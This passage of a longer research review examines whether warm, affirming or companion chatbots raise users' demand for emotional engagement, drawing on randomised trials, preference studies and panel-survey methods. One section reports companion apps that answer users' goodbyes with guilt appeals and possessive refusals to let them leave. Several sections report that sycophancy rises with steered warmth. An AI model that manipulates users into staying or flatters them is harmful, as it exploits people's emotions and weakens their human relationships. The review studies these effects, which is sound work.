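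Developers can limit drift. Lu and colleagues did so by keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range on the scale. On prompts that assign the model a role to draw out harmful replies, this reduced such replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests, including one of emotional intelligence. A similar limit might weaken the supply response while leaving the model able to comfort people.

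### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot is asking for less interaction, at least for the moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

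The share of replies that pressured users to stay was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app, had no such replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In others, a character grabbed the user by the arm or otherwise refused to let them go.

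These appeals came after four exchanges in a new conversation, before the user had shown any sign of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the appeals are part of the apps' default behaviour. Like the characters that some teenagers described as upset at being left, these apps supply emotion when the user starts to leave, without being asked for it.

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, while the other five apps earn more when people stay longer. That makes a commercial motive plausible, but six apps are too few to separate it from other differences between them. The appeals could also have arisen without anyone designing them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters that the app displayed. If many users enjoy possessive characters, popularity alone could lead the app to show those characters to newcomers who hadn't asked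 for them.

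## Trials that change how warm or affirming the model is

A clingy chatbot may briefly prolong a conversation, but tests of the chatbot alone cannot show whether the user will later want more affection. Two trials that randomly assigned people to different models for several weeks provide the best evidence on whether k, the demand for emotional intensity that each unit of supply creates, is positive.

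### Setting the dose of warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues set each model's warmth by changing these numbers at one of the middle layers with a steering vector, which is itself a list of numbers. They found the vector using nearly 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies written by language models. Adding it makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely.

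The dose is the amount of the vector added to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At +1, one full copy, the model becomes sociable, with jokes, simulated feelings and claims about its own life. At 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is formal and impersonal. The trial also used doses of +0.5 and −0.5. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, while the replies stayed about as coherent. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a dose of +0.28.

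The model's sycophancy score also rose, from 36.9% to 88.6%, as the vector's dose increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Participants with warm models therefore probably received more flattery as well as more affection, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, who earned £12 an hour and talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed government policy. Separately, half had a model that remembered their earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started were still taking part on the last day.

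The main analysis compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. It leaves out the unmodified model, which had changed its manner in tests when simulated users asked it to.

| What participants reported (scales of 0 to 100) | When they were asked | Warm models' lead over cold |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | After each conversation | 7.4 |
| The model was likeable | After each conversation | 5.4 |
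| The model was helpful | After each conversation | 0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| They felt understood and connected | Weekly | 10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations had finished | Weekly | 6.0 |
| They relied on the model | Weekly | 2.7 |
| They felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | 2.5 |
| The model was more like a friend than a tool | Weekly | 14.5 |
| They were likely to seek AI companionship in future | End of trial | 5.8 |

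The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4, but only about half of the change came from people getting tired of warmth. Ratings of the warm models fell only a little, by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the trial. Ratings of the cold models rose by slightly more, as people came to like them better.

Warm models also left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit faded too. After four weeks, participants with warm models were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than those with cold ones, and no better connected to other people. The estimates are precise enough that any average benefit or harm over a month was probably very small. Improved health therefore does not explain any greater desire for AI companionship among people with warm models.

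Another possible reason is that warm models made AI seem more conscious, raising participants' ratings by 11 points. People who think a chatbot has feelings may have more reason to return to it, though the trial did not test whether this belief increased demand.

### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues used the weekly question about sadness, their measure of separation distress, as a proxy for wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was as a proxy for liking. They estimated whether each person's wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

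Warm models made the pattern more common, with one extra case for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. That is a difference of about four percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The result is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.025 in a test that looked only for an increase, or about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. The evidence is stronger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

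"Dependency" is a strong word for what the team measured. The classification depends only on the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts as a case. The team also measured wanting with four answers to a single question. Distress at separation does not amount to attachment on its own, as the review Dolan describes makes clear.

The timing of the sadness is also a problem. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warm models, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" had meant only a break until Monday, so participants could have been sadder in the final week without having become more attached. The average difference of 6 points between warm and cold models is good evidence that warmth increases separation distress,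 but the late rise is weak evidence that distress keeps building with use.

The trial also included one behavioral test. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four percent said goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the survey question measured something real. Yet people with warm models were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

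### The claim of self-reinforcing demand

The trial's main evidence for a demand response is the 5.8-point rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship. The analysis adjusts for participants' answers to the same question before the trial. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, prior loneliness or a taste for warmth can't plausibly explain the rise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 8.5 points, so the effect is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

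Kirk and colleagues go further and suggest that such AI may create self-reinforcing cycles of demand. In support, they report that people with more separation distress also had stronger intentions to seek companionship (coefficient 0.504), and that this link was somewhat stronger with warm models. They rightly call this evidence "associative", since they randomly assigned the warmth but not the distress. A lonely participant might feel sad when the conversations end and also plan to find a companion app, without the sadness causing the plan.

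It is also unclear how long the rise in intentions lasts. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and reported their intentions roughly a month later. Those who had talked to a warm model were no more likely to want AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Warmth may have to be repeated before it changes what people want, or one session may have had an effect that faded during the month without the model. The effect of twenty sessions might fade as well, but participants in the four-week trial answered on their last day of use, too early to show whether it did. Comparisons between the two studies are also less reliable because people were not assigned between them at random.

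In the two-equation model, the loop gain depends on k and also on r, the share of demand that carries over from one week to the next. A response that disappears within days therefore does little to sustain the loop.

### When more warmth lowers demand

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship were all highest at the half dose of warmth (+0.5) and lower at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A model that claims to have lived a life may put people off in a similar way.

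This complicates the two-equation model, in which each unit of supply adds the same amount of demand. If the trial's curve holds more generally, extra warmth increases demand until the model is moderately warm, then reduces it. A chatbot that kept getting warmer would eventually put the user off, and the loop would stop on its own. The typical 2025 model was just below the peak, so making it somewhat warmer could still have increased demand.

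The peak may protect users less than it appears to. It is an average, and some people may want far more warmth than most. The trial had only two warm doses, so the true peak could be somewhat higher or lower than +0.5. More importantly, the full-dose model was intensely affectionate on the first day, before participants had got to know it. Ines would have found an endearment from her chatbot odd on that first Sunday, but by the third week she had asked for one. Warmth that grows gradually at the user's request might remain welcome well past the level at which the trial's participants drew back.

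### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied affirmation instead of warmth, giving GPT-4o different instructions but keeping its tone the same. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass through the model removed any leftover praise. Some of their five studies also included a challenging version that pointed out flaws in users' thinking.

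The first three studies examined what people get from a single conversation. In one, 228 people rated understanding and validation as much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical advice as about equally important from either. Yet when 391 other people discussed a personal problem with one of the models, the sycophantic version provided more understanding and validation, though it was no better at giving information. The standardised differences (d) were 0.54 for emotional support and 0.73 for validation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

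In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with the AI and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second effect resembles satiation and may make people less inclined to raise the problem with a friend.

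The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. A control group had no AI conversations. Everyone else had 12 conversations with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, each about a personal matter chosen from a list of 16. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Affirmation is most likely to matter in such cases, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

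Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. They preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This is a second randomised result suggesting that supply increases demand, and it comes from a different country, model and kind of supply. The effect is small, though, and being inclined to use one particular chatbot is not quite the same as wanting more affirmation.

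The difference appeared early and stayed about the same for all three weeks. It should have grown if much of each week's extra demand carried over to the next. With the illustrative r of 0.6 from the two-equation model, the effect of a fixed increase in supply would nearly double between the first week and the third. The steady difference suggests that participants quickly formed an opinion of their chatbot and kept it, and that little extra demand built up over the three weeks.

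Participants' feeling of being understood by the AI did rise over the three weeks, and rose faster with the sycophantic version, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined over the month, and declined faster with warmer models. The results may differ because the first trial varied how much the chatbot agreed with people, while the trial by Kirk and colleagues varied how sociable it was. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and invented feelings sooner than of hearing that they are right. But the trials also used different models, topics and questions, so this explanation is a guess.

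Participants with the sycophantic version also became less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral version, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before and felt about as well understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for participants with the neutral version. A statistical analysis suggests that this narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. That share is less certain than the fall itself, because the experiment did not control how understood participants felt. The researchers had also planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

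A fall in satisfaction could contribute to the slower loop proposed in the essay on socioaffective alignment, in which easy company from AI makes human relationships less rewarding and so increases the need for AI. The trial provides some evidence for the first step but none for the next, since nobody withdrew from other people during the three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. If affirmation mainly affected lonely people, the comparison by social ties should have shown it, although a trial of this size could miss moderate differences between groups.

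### Which style people choose

People may also get more affirmation by choosing a more affirming model. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people chatted briefly with each of the three unlabeled versions and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

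This does not show that people want more affirmation than chatbots already give them, because an ordinary chatbot was not among the options. The researchers had removed praise from the neutral version, which made it less affirming than an ordinary chatbot.

Two studies that did include an ordinary chatbot found no preference for a more sycophantic one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and another 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants rated two sycophantic versions no higher than the default model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. They found a version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small preference for extra flattery could have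 gone undetected.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 1,510 US adults made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others, to one told to make them feel confident in whatever they were leaning towards. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this evidence was weaker (p < 0.10). For 1% of participants, their choice of which chatbot to use again determined which one they got later. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best.

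People may want less validation when deciding how to split three dollars than after a breakup. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) studied emotional situations directly in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, but with only 51 participants. For each of 12 scenarios, participants chose between three prewritten replies: unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional. They often chose the deeply emotional reply for good news, such as a promotion or a dream job. Moderate replies were more popular for regret over past mistakes, and for a breakup participants leaned more towards moderate or unemotional replies. The preferred intensity varied across the scenarios overall, but the differences between particular pairs were too uncertain to rely on.

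Afterwards, participants rated moderate and deep replies almost identically on average, at 7.98 and 7.96, and unemotional ones at 4.96. Ratings of the deep replies varied much more. Some people's general preferences also changed during the roughly hour-long session. Fourteen wanted more emotion than they had at the start, including all six who had preferred none. Nine moved from deep to moderate, often because the deep replies had seemed exaggerated or artificial. Exposure to emotional replies may raise demand in some people and lower it in others, but there was no comparison group, so some of these changes could simply reflect people answering inconsistently.

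These results, together with the peak at a moderate dose, make it unlikely that most people would keep choosing increasingly affirming models. They are weaker evidence about the small group of very heavy users, who would barely affect an average and may not volunteer for such studies.

### The loop cut open

In the two long trials, the researchers fixed how much emotional intensity the model supplied and measured how much users then sought, but users' demand could not change that supply. Engineers sometimes study feedback systems the same way, by disconnecting one part, feeding in a fixed signal and measuring the output.

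The steering vector controlled the chatbot's style more reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions, which users can override more easily, but they cleared the chat history after every conversation. If a participant coaxed the chatbot into being more affectionate, it returned to its assigned style in the next session.

Neither trial could record an increase in visits, because the researchers decided how often people talked to the model. Someone who would have opened the app every morning, as Ines did by the sixth week, completed the same schedule as someone who would have quit after two days.

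The memory feature in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest to a model that adapts over time. Participants clearly noticed the feature, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or became attached to it. This is mild evidence against one way the loop could form. However, the model remembered facts about the user and what they had discussed, while its warmth stayed at the assigned level.

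Measuring one half of the loop can still suggest how large the whole loop's effect might be. Over four weeks, warm models raised the intention to seek companionship by about 6 points out of 100 more than cold ones did. If a loop had gradually made the average participant's cold model warm over the same period, it would probably have added no more than 6 points, because the participant would have spent less time with a warm model. This suggests that a loop is unlikely to greatly change the average user within a month. But an average of 6 points could also mean that one person in ten moved by 60 points and nobody else moved.

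The estimate also assumes that people respond the same way to warmth they asked for as to warmth they received without asking. In both trials, the model was equally warm or affirming whatever participants did, so participants had little chance to learn that asking for more would work. Ines asked her chatbot to be a close friend, and it immediately became more affectionate. If this encouraged her to ask for more, her demand response could be stronger than any these trials measured.

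## Trials that change how much and about what people talk to a model

The trials of warmth and affirmation kept everyone on a fixed schedule, so they could not show what happens when people talk to an AI more often or confide in it more. Other trials have varied how much people talk to an AI, or what they talk about, by assigning topics, asking people to start having personal conversations or blocking their access to AI. Most of these trials used ordinary chatbots, which could respond to whatever users brought up.

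### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside OpenAI's study of its usage logs. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of topic. One group received a personal prompt each day, such as to reflect on what they were most grateful for. Another received a daily non-personal prompt, such as to discuss how historical events had shaped modern technology. The third could talk about anything. The researchers also divided each group between text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice, which made nine combinations.

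Participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and the average hardly changed over the four weeks. They could talk for longer, and one person averaged almost 28 minutes. If daily conversation had made the typical participant want more of it, the average should have risen. This is some evidence against a strong loop among ordinary users within a month, though people completing a research task may stop once they have done enough.

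Neither the topic nor the mode had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT or problematic use. An early version of the paper reported small differences. For example, people with personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent than people with open topics. Those results came from comparing people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. This is risky because the assignment affected how much time people spent, so matching them on time undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for the text group.

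The trial was also poorly suited to detecting dependence. The researchers first measured it after a week of conversations, so any dependence that had developed by then counted as part of the starting level. Even then, the average was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In all conditions, people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Because participants chose how long to spend, this does not show that the extra time caused these outcomes. A crisis such as her father's illness could lead Ines both to talk for longer and to end the month lonelier. Dependence could also lead people to spend more time with the chatbot. Time spent is itself a sign of demand, so it may correlate with dependence partly because both measure demand.

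### What participants wanted afterwards

Shi and colleagues examined a different outcome in the same 981 people. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to vent to or talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from two of the three groups.

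| Assigned topic | Would choose AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity alone does not explain the shift. Compared with the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal group and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group, after adjusting for starting preferences. This is good evidence that confiding in a model makes people more willing to confide in it again.

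However, the effect may be smaller than it looks. The personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group at the start, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large between random groups of about 330 people. Dropout could explain this gap. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis, which excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys. Someone who disliked confiding in ChatGPT had more reason to give up if the daily prompts were personal. Adjusting for starting preferences would only partly correct for this, because people who came to dislike confiding in ChatGPT during the month would also be missing.

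Shi and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to measure 13 behaviours in the conversations, and 12 of them predicted later preferences. Users whose feelings the model validated one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of choosing AI afterwards (odds ratio 1.98). That is the difference between a 30% chance of choosing AI and a 46% chance. The odds ratio for users sharing their problems was almost the same, at 1.91. The two associations probably overlap, because people who share problems give a model more feelings to validate and the analysis tested each behaviour separately. The researchers also did not assign either behaviour, so people who were already warming to AI may have shared more.

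ChatGPT behaved in more emotionally engaging ways in the group assigned personal topics than in the other two. Assigning personal topics thus increased both the emotional engagement the model supplied and how much of it users later wanted, in the same people and within the same month. This comes closer to showing the whole loop than the trials of warmth did.

Researchers still need a way to separate r, the demand in the two-equation model that carries over regardless of the replies, from km, the demand that passes through the chatbot. The trial measured the two together. After a month of discussing their problems every day, people might be more willing to do so again out of habit, even if the replies had been cold. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth raised people's interest in AI companionship, which suggests that km is above zero but doesn't show how much of the shift it accounts for.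 To find out, researchers would have to give some people in the personal group a model that stayed cool.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

The laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues were much shorter. In the main analysis, 944 people described a recent emotional experience in a five-minute text chat with either an AI or another participant. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, and human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The gap appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

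Most of the difference between the two groups after the conversation seems to come from people who discovered that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared. In the human group, the share wanting an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. In the AI group, it was 67.7% beforehand and barely changed. The question was worded slightly differently before and after the conversation, and no group went without a conversation, so the experiments cannot establish how much each listener changed people's preferences.

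Changes in people's beliefs fit this reading. People found human listeners 1.2 points less judgmental, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. But they also rated the AI's emotional support about one point higher than they had predicted. People who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI's support as high as those who had chosen the AI had expected it to be.

If demand rises because people learn that a chatbot is better than they thought, the increase should come early and then stop. Once someone knows that a chatbot can comfort them, they learn little from another comforting reply. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the extra willingness to seek advice from a sycophantic AI followed this pattern. This kind of learning can lead many people to use AI without making any of them want more and more of it.

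In the experiments, people who had chosen an AI perceived more empathy in its replies than people who had wanted a human did, although a classifier found the replies to both groups equally empathetic. A study that relied on users' ratings of a chatbot's warmth could therefore mistake a difference in users' attitudes for evidence that the chatbot supplies more warmth to users who seek it.

### How emotional use can begin by accident

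In the essay *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of a confidant as path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices and experiences influence later ones. They argue that people often start confiding in a chatbot without intending to. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help write a tense email and mentions being furious with a colleague. The reply is sympathetic as well as useful, and the next time something goes wrong at work, the person turns to the chatbot for sympathy. They compare this to a friendship between colleagues who begin by working together and gradually come to confide in each other.

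Part of its evidence that this is common is an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, where many members had started by using a general-purpose chatbot for something else. The open-ended group in the 28-day trial is further evidence. A classifier labeled only 9.6% of that group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet willingness to choose AI rose by nearly as much. A few emotional exchanges may be enough to change someone's preference, or people may be more impressed by a chatbot's support when they raised the subject themselves.

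The essay also argues that path dependence should be stronger with AI than with human friends, because a chatbot is always available and never tired or distracted. That is plausible, but the 28-day trial did not compare the two. In the laboratory, people talked to either an AI or a human, and talking to a human seems to have changed their preferences more.

Path dependence is also easy to confuse with a reinforcing loop. In the two-equation model, if the gain is below one, an accidental start has no permanent effect, because demand returns to the same resting level wherever it began. A sympathetic reply to a request about an email could permanently change someone's habits only if the gain is above one, so that the initial rise keeps growing, or if the experience permanently changes something else, such as the user's belief about what a chatbot can do. The final survey in the 28-day trial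 came at the end of the daily use, too early to show whether the new preferences would last.

### What people do when the study is over

A few researchers have checked what people do once nobody is asking them to use a chatbot. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university. Some students chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, while others texted a first-year student they did not know or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. After the trial, students paired with another person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by chatbot users and then journal writers.

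Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but its users were not the keenest to continue. This may mean that empathy was not the main thing that brought people back. However, students with human partners had other reasons to keep going, since a person can text first or feel ignored if nobody answers. Students were keener to continue with the chatbot than with the journal, perhaps because the chatbot itself drew them back, or perhaps only because a one-line journal is easy to abandon.

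Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty popular assistants. If using AI keeps people wanting it, whether out of habit or because of its replies, the two-week group should end up wanting it less than the one-day group.

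Two weeks after the study, those who had given up AI for longer reported spending less time with it than the others, by 0.43 standard deviations, but data from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in time, messages or sessions. After making an effort to abstain, people may have overstated how much they had cut down. The records also covered only ChatGPT, so they would not show a fall in the use of other assistants.

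Neither measure rebounded, so a period without AI does not seem to have left most participants craving it. However, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the result is weak evidence about people who depend on a chatbot for affection.

### Why trials disagree about loneliness

Talking to an AI could also increase demand indirectly, by making people lonelier. In the largest test of this, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Personal and emotional use of AI rose substantially in the first group. Compared with the control group, its members also became lonelier and less satisfied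 with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial of 12,365 people. Participants enjoyed their conversations with AI even though their well-being declined. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. For example, someone might spend an evening telling a chatbot about a quarrel instead of phoning her sister. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers cannot check it against what the chatbots wrote. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, specifies that they would never see the conversations and that participants would keep their own count of the days on which they had one.

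The registration also lists a direct measure of demand, the amount people would have to be paid to give up personal AI conversations for a week, but the paper's headline results concern well-being. The rise in AI use isn't evidence that demand increased either, because the researchers had asked participants to use AI more.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

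Within the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn increases its effect on them. But they did not experimentally vary either the desire or the perception, so it is uncertain which causes which. Their measure of impact also combined help and harm, so a large impact could mean that someone's friendships had improved.

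Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, each conversation lasted 15 minutes, and chatbots that were friendly and empathetic as well as helpful had the largest effect. The relief recurred when people talked to one daily for a week.

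| Trial | Comparison | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Before and after each conversation | 1 week | Fell after conversations |
| UBC | Chatbot or journal | 2 weeks | No better with the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Different topics and modes | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
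| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | 4 weeks | Higher with the conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Lower after two weeks without AI |

The short-term relief and the longer-term harm are compatible. Comfort from one conversation may wear off by the next morning, while missed dinners with friends add up. Together they would create the conditions for negative reinforcement, and people would turn to AI to relieve loneliness that their use of it was deepening. But the two findings come from different people using different chatbots, and no trial has shown both in the same group.

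Differences in trial size explain some of the null results. According to the French registration, 8,000 participants would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a trial of 183 people would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4, or somewhat less after adjustment for starting scores, and a comparison of two topic groups in the 981-person trial only differences of about 0.2. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks, an effect they could detect partly because they surveyed each person several times. The smaller trials could easily have missed an effect of that size. A very large trial, however, can find differences that are statistically clear but too small for most people to notice.

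Everyone in the 981-person trial talked to a chatbot, as did everyone in the trial of warm and cold models by Kirk and colleagues. If talking to any AI makes people slightly lonelier, perhaps by replacing time with other people, the effect would occur in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Only trials that change how much people use AI can detect it.

Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person, and 7.7% of their comments about it described turning to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the loss of human contact may have little to do with how affectionate the model was. If so, making a chatbot less flattering would do little to prevent it.

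The 981-person trial produced both a null and a positive result because it measured different outcomes. People can become willing to discuss a problem with ChatGPT without feeling distressed when it is unavailable, so their preferences can shift well before a dependence questionnaire detects a change. The shift was also in whom people would choose to confide in, and someone who switches from a friend to a chatbot may not want more comfort than before.

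## Surveys that follow the same people for months

The trials lasted four weeks at most, which may be too short to reveal a slow loop in which chatbot use replaces time with friends and the resulting loneliness increases use. Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions at intervals, can cover a year or more. But researchers don't assign participants to use chatbots more or less, so they have to infer causes from the order in which use and loneliness change.

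### How a cross-lagged model works

The usual tool is the cross-lagged panel model. Each round of the survey is a wave, and the simplest version has two equations (leaving out constants):

use at wave 2 = a × use at wave 1 + b × loneliness at wave 1

loneliness at wave 2 = c × loneliness at wave 1 + d × use at wave 1

The coefficients a and c measure how much people's use and loneliness carry over from wave 1 to wave 2. The cross-lags, b and d, link each variable at wave 1 to the other at wave 2. A positive b means that of two people who used chatbots equally at wave 1, the lonelier one tended to use them more at wave 2. A positive d means that of two people who were equally lonely at wave 1, the heavier user tended to be lonelier at wave 2. If both are positive, that would suggest, but not prove, that use and loneliness reinforce each other.

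Both can be positive even if neither affects the other. The four invented people below each have a usual level of loneliness and of chatbot use, on scales from 0 to 10. At wave 1, each happens to be one point away from their usual level on one of the two scales. By wave 2, all four are back at their usual levels.

| Person | Usual loneliness and use | Loneliness, wave 1 | Use, wave 1 | Loneliness, wave 2 | Use, wave 2 |
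|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 and 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 and 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 and 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Anna and Ben are equally lonely at wave 1, but Anna uses chatbots more, and she is lonelier than Ben at wave 2. Carla and Dev use chatbots equally at wave 1, but Carla is lonelier, and she uses them more than Dev at wave 2. Fitting the model to these four people yields a value of 1 for both b and d. This happens because one survey measures someone's usual loneliness imperfectly, and heavy use is a sign of loneliness that the score missed.

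Comparing each person with their own average removes this illusion. Anna was less lonely than usual at wave 1, and her use did not fall afterwards. Dev used chatbots more than usual and did not become lonelier, so both cross-lags are zero. The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model makes this comparison by separating each person's stable level from the ups and downs around it. It needs at least three waves, because two are not enough to tell a usual level from a passing change.

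Even the better version cannot rule out a temporary event, such as Ines's father's illness, as the explanation. Waves that are too far apart can also hide which change came first. If they were four months apart, all six weeks of Ines's story could fall between two waves, and her use and loneliness would seem to have risen together.

### A year of surveys in four countries

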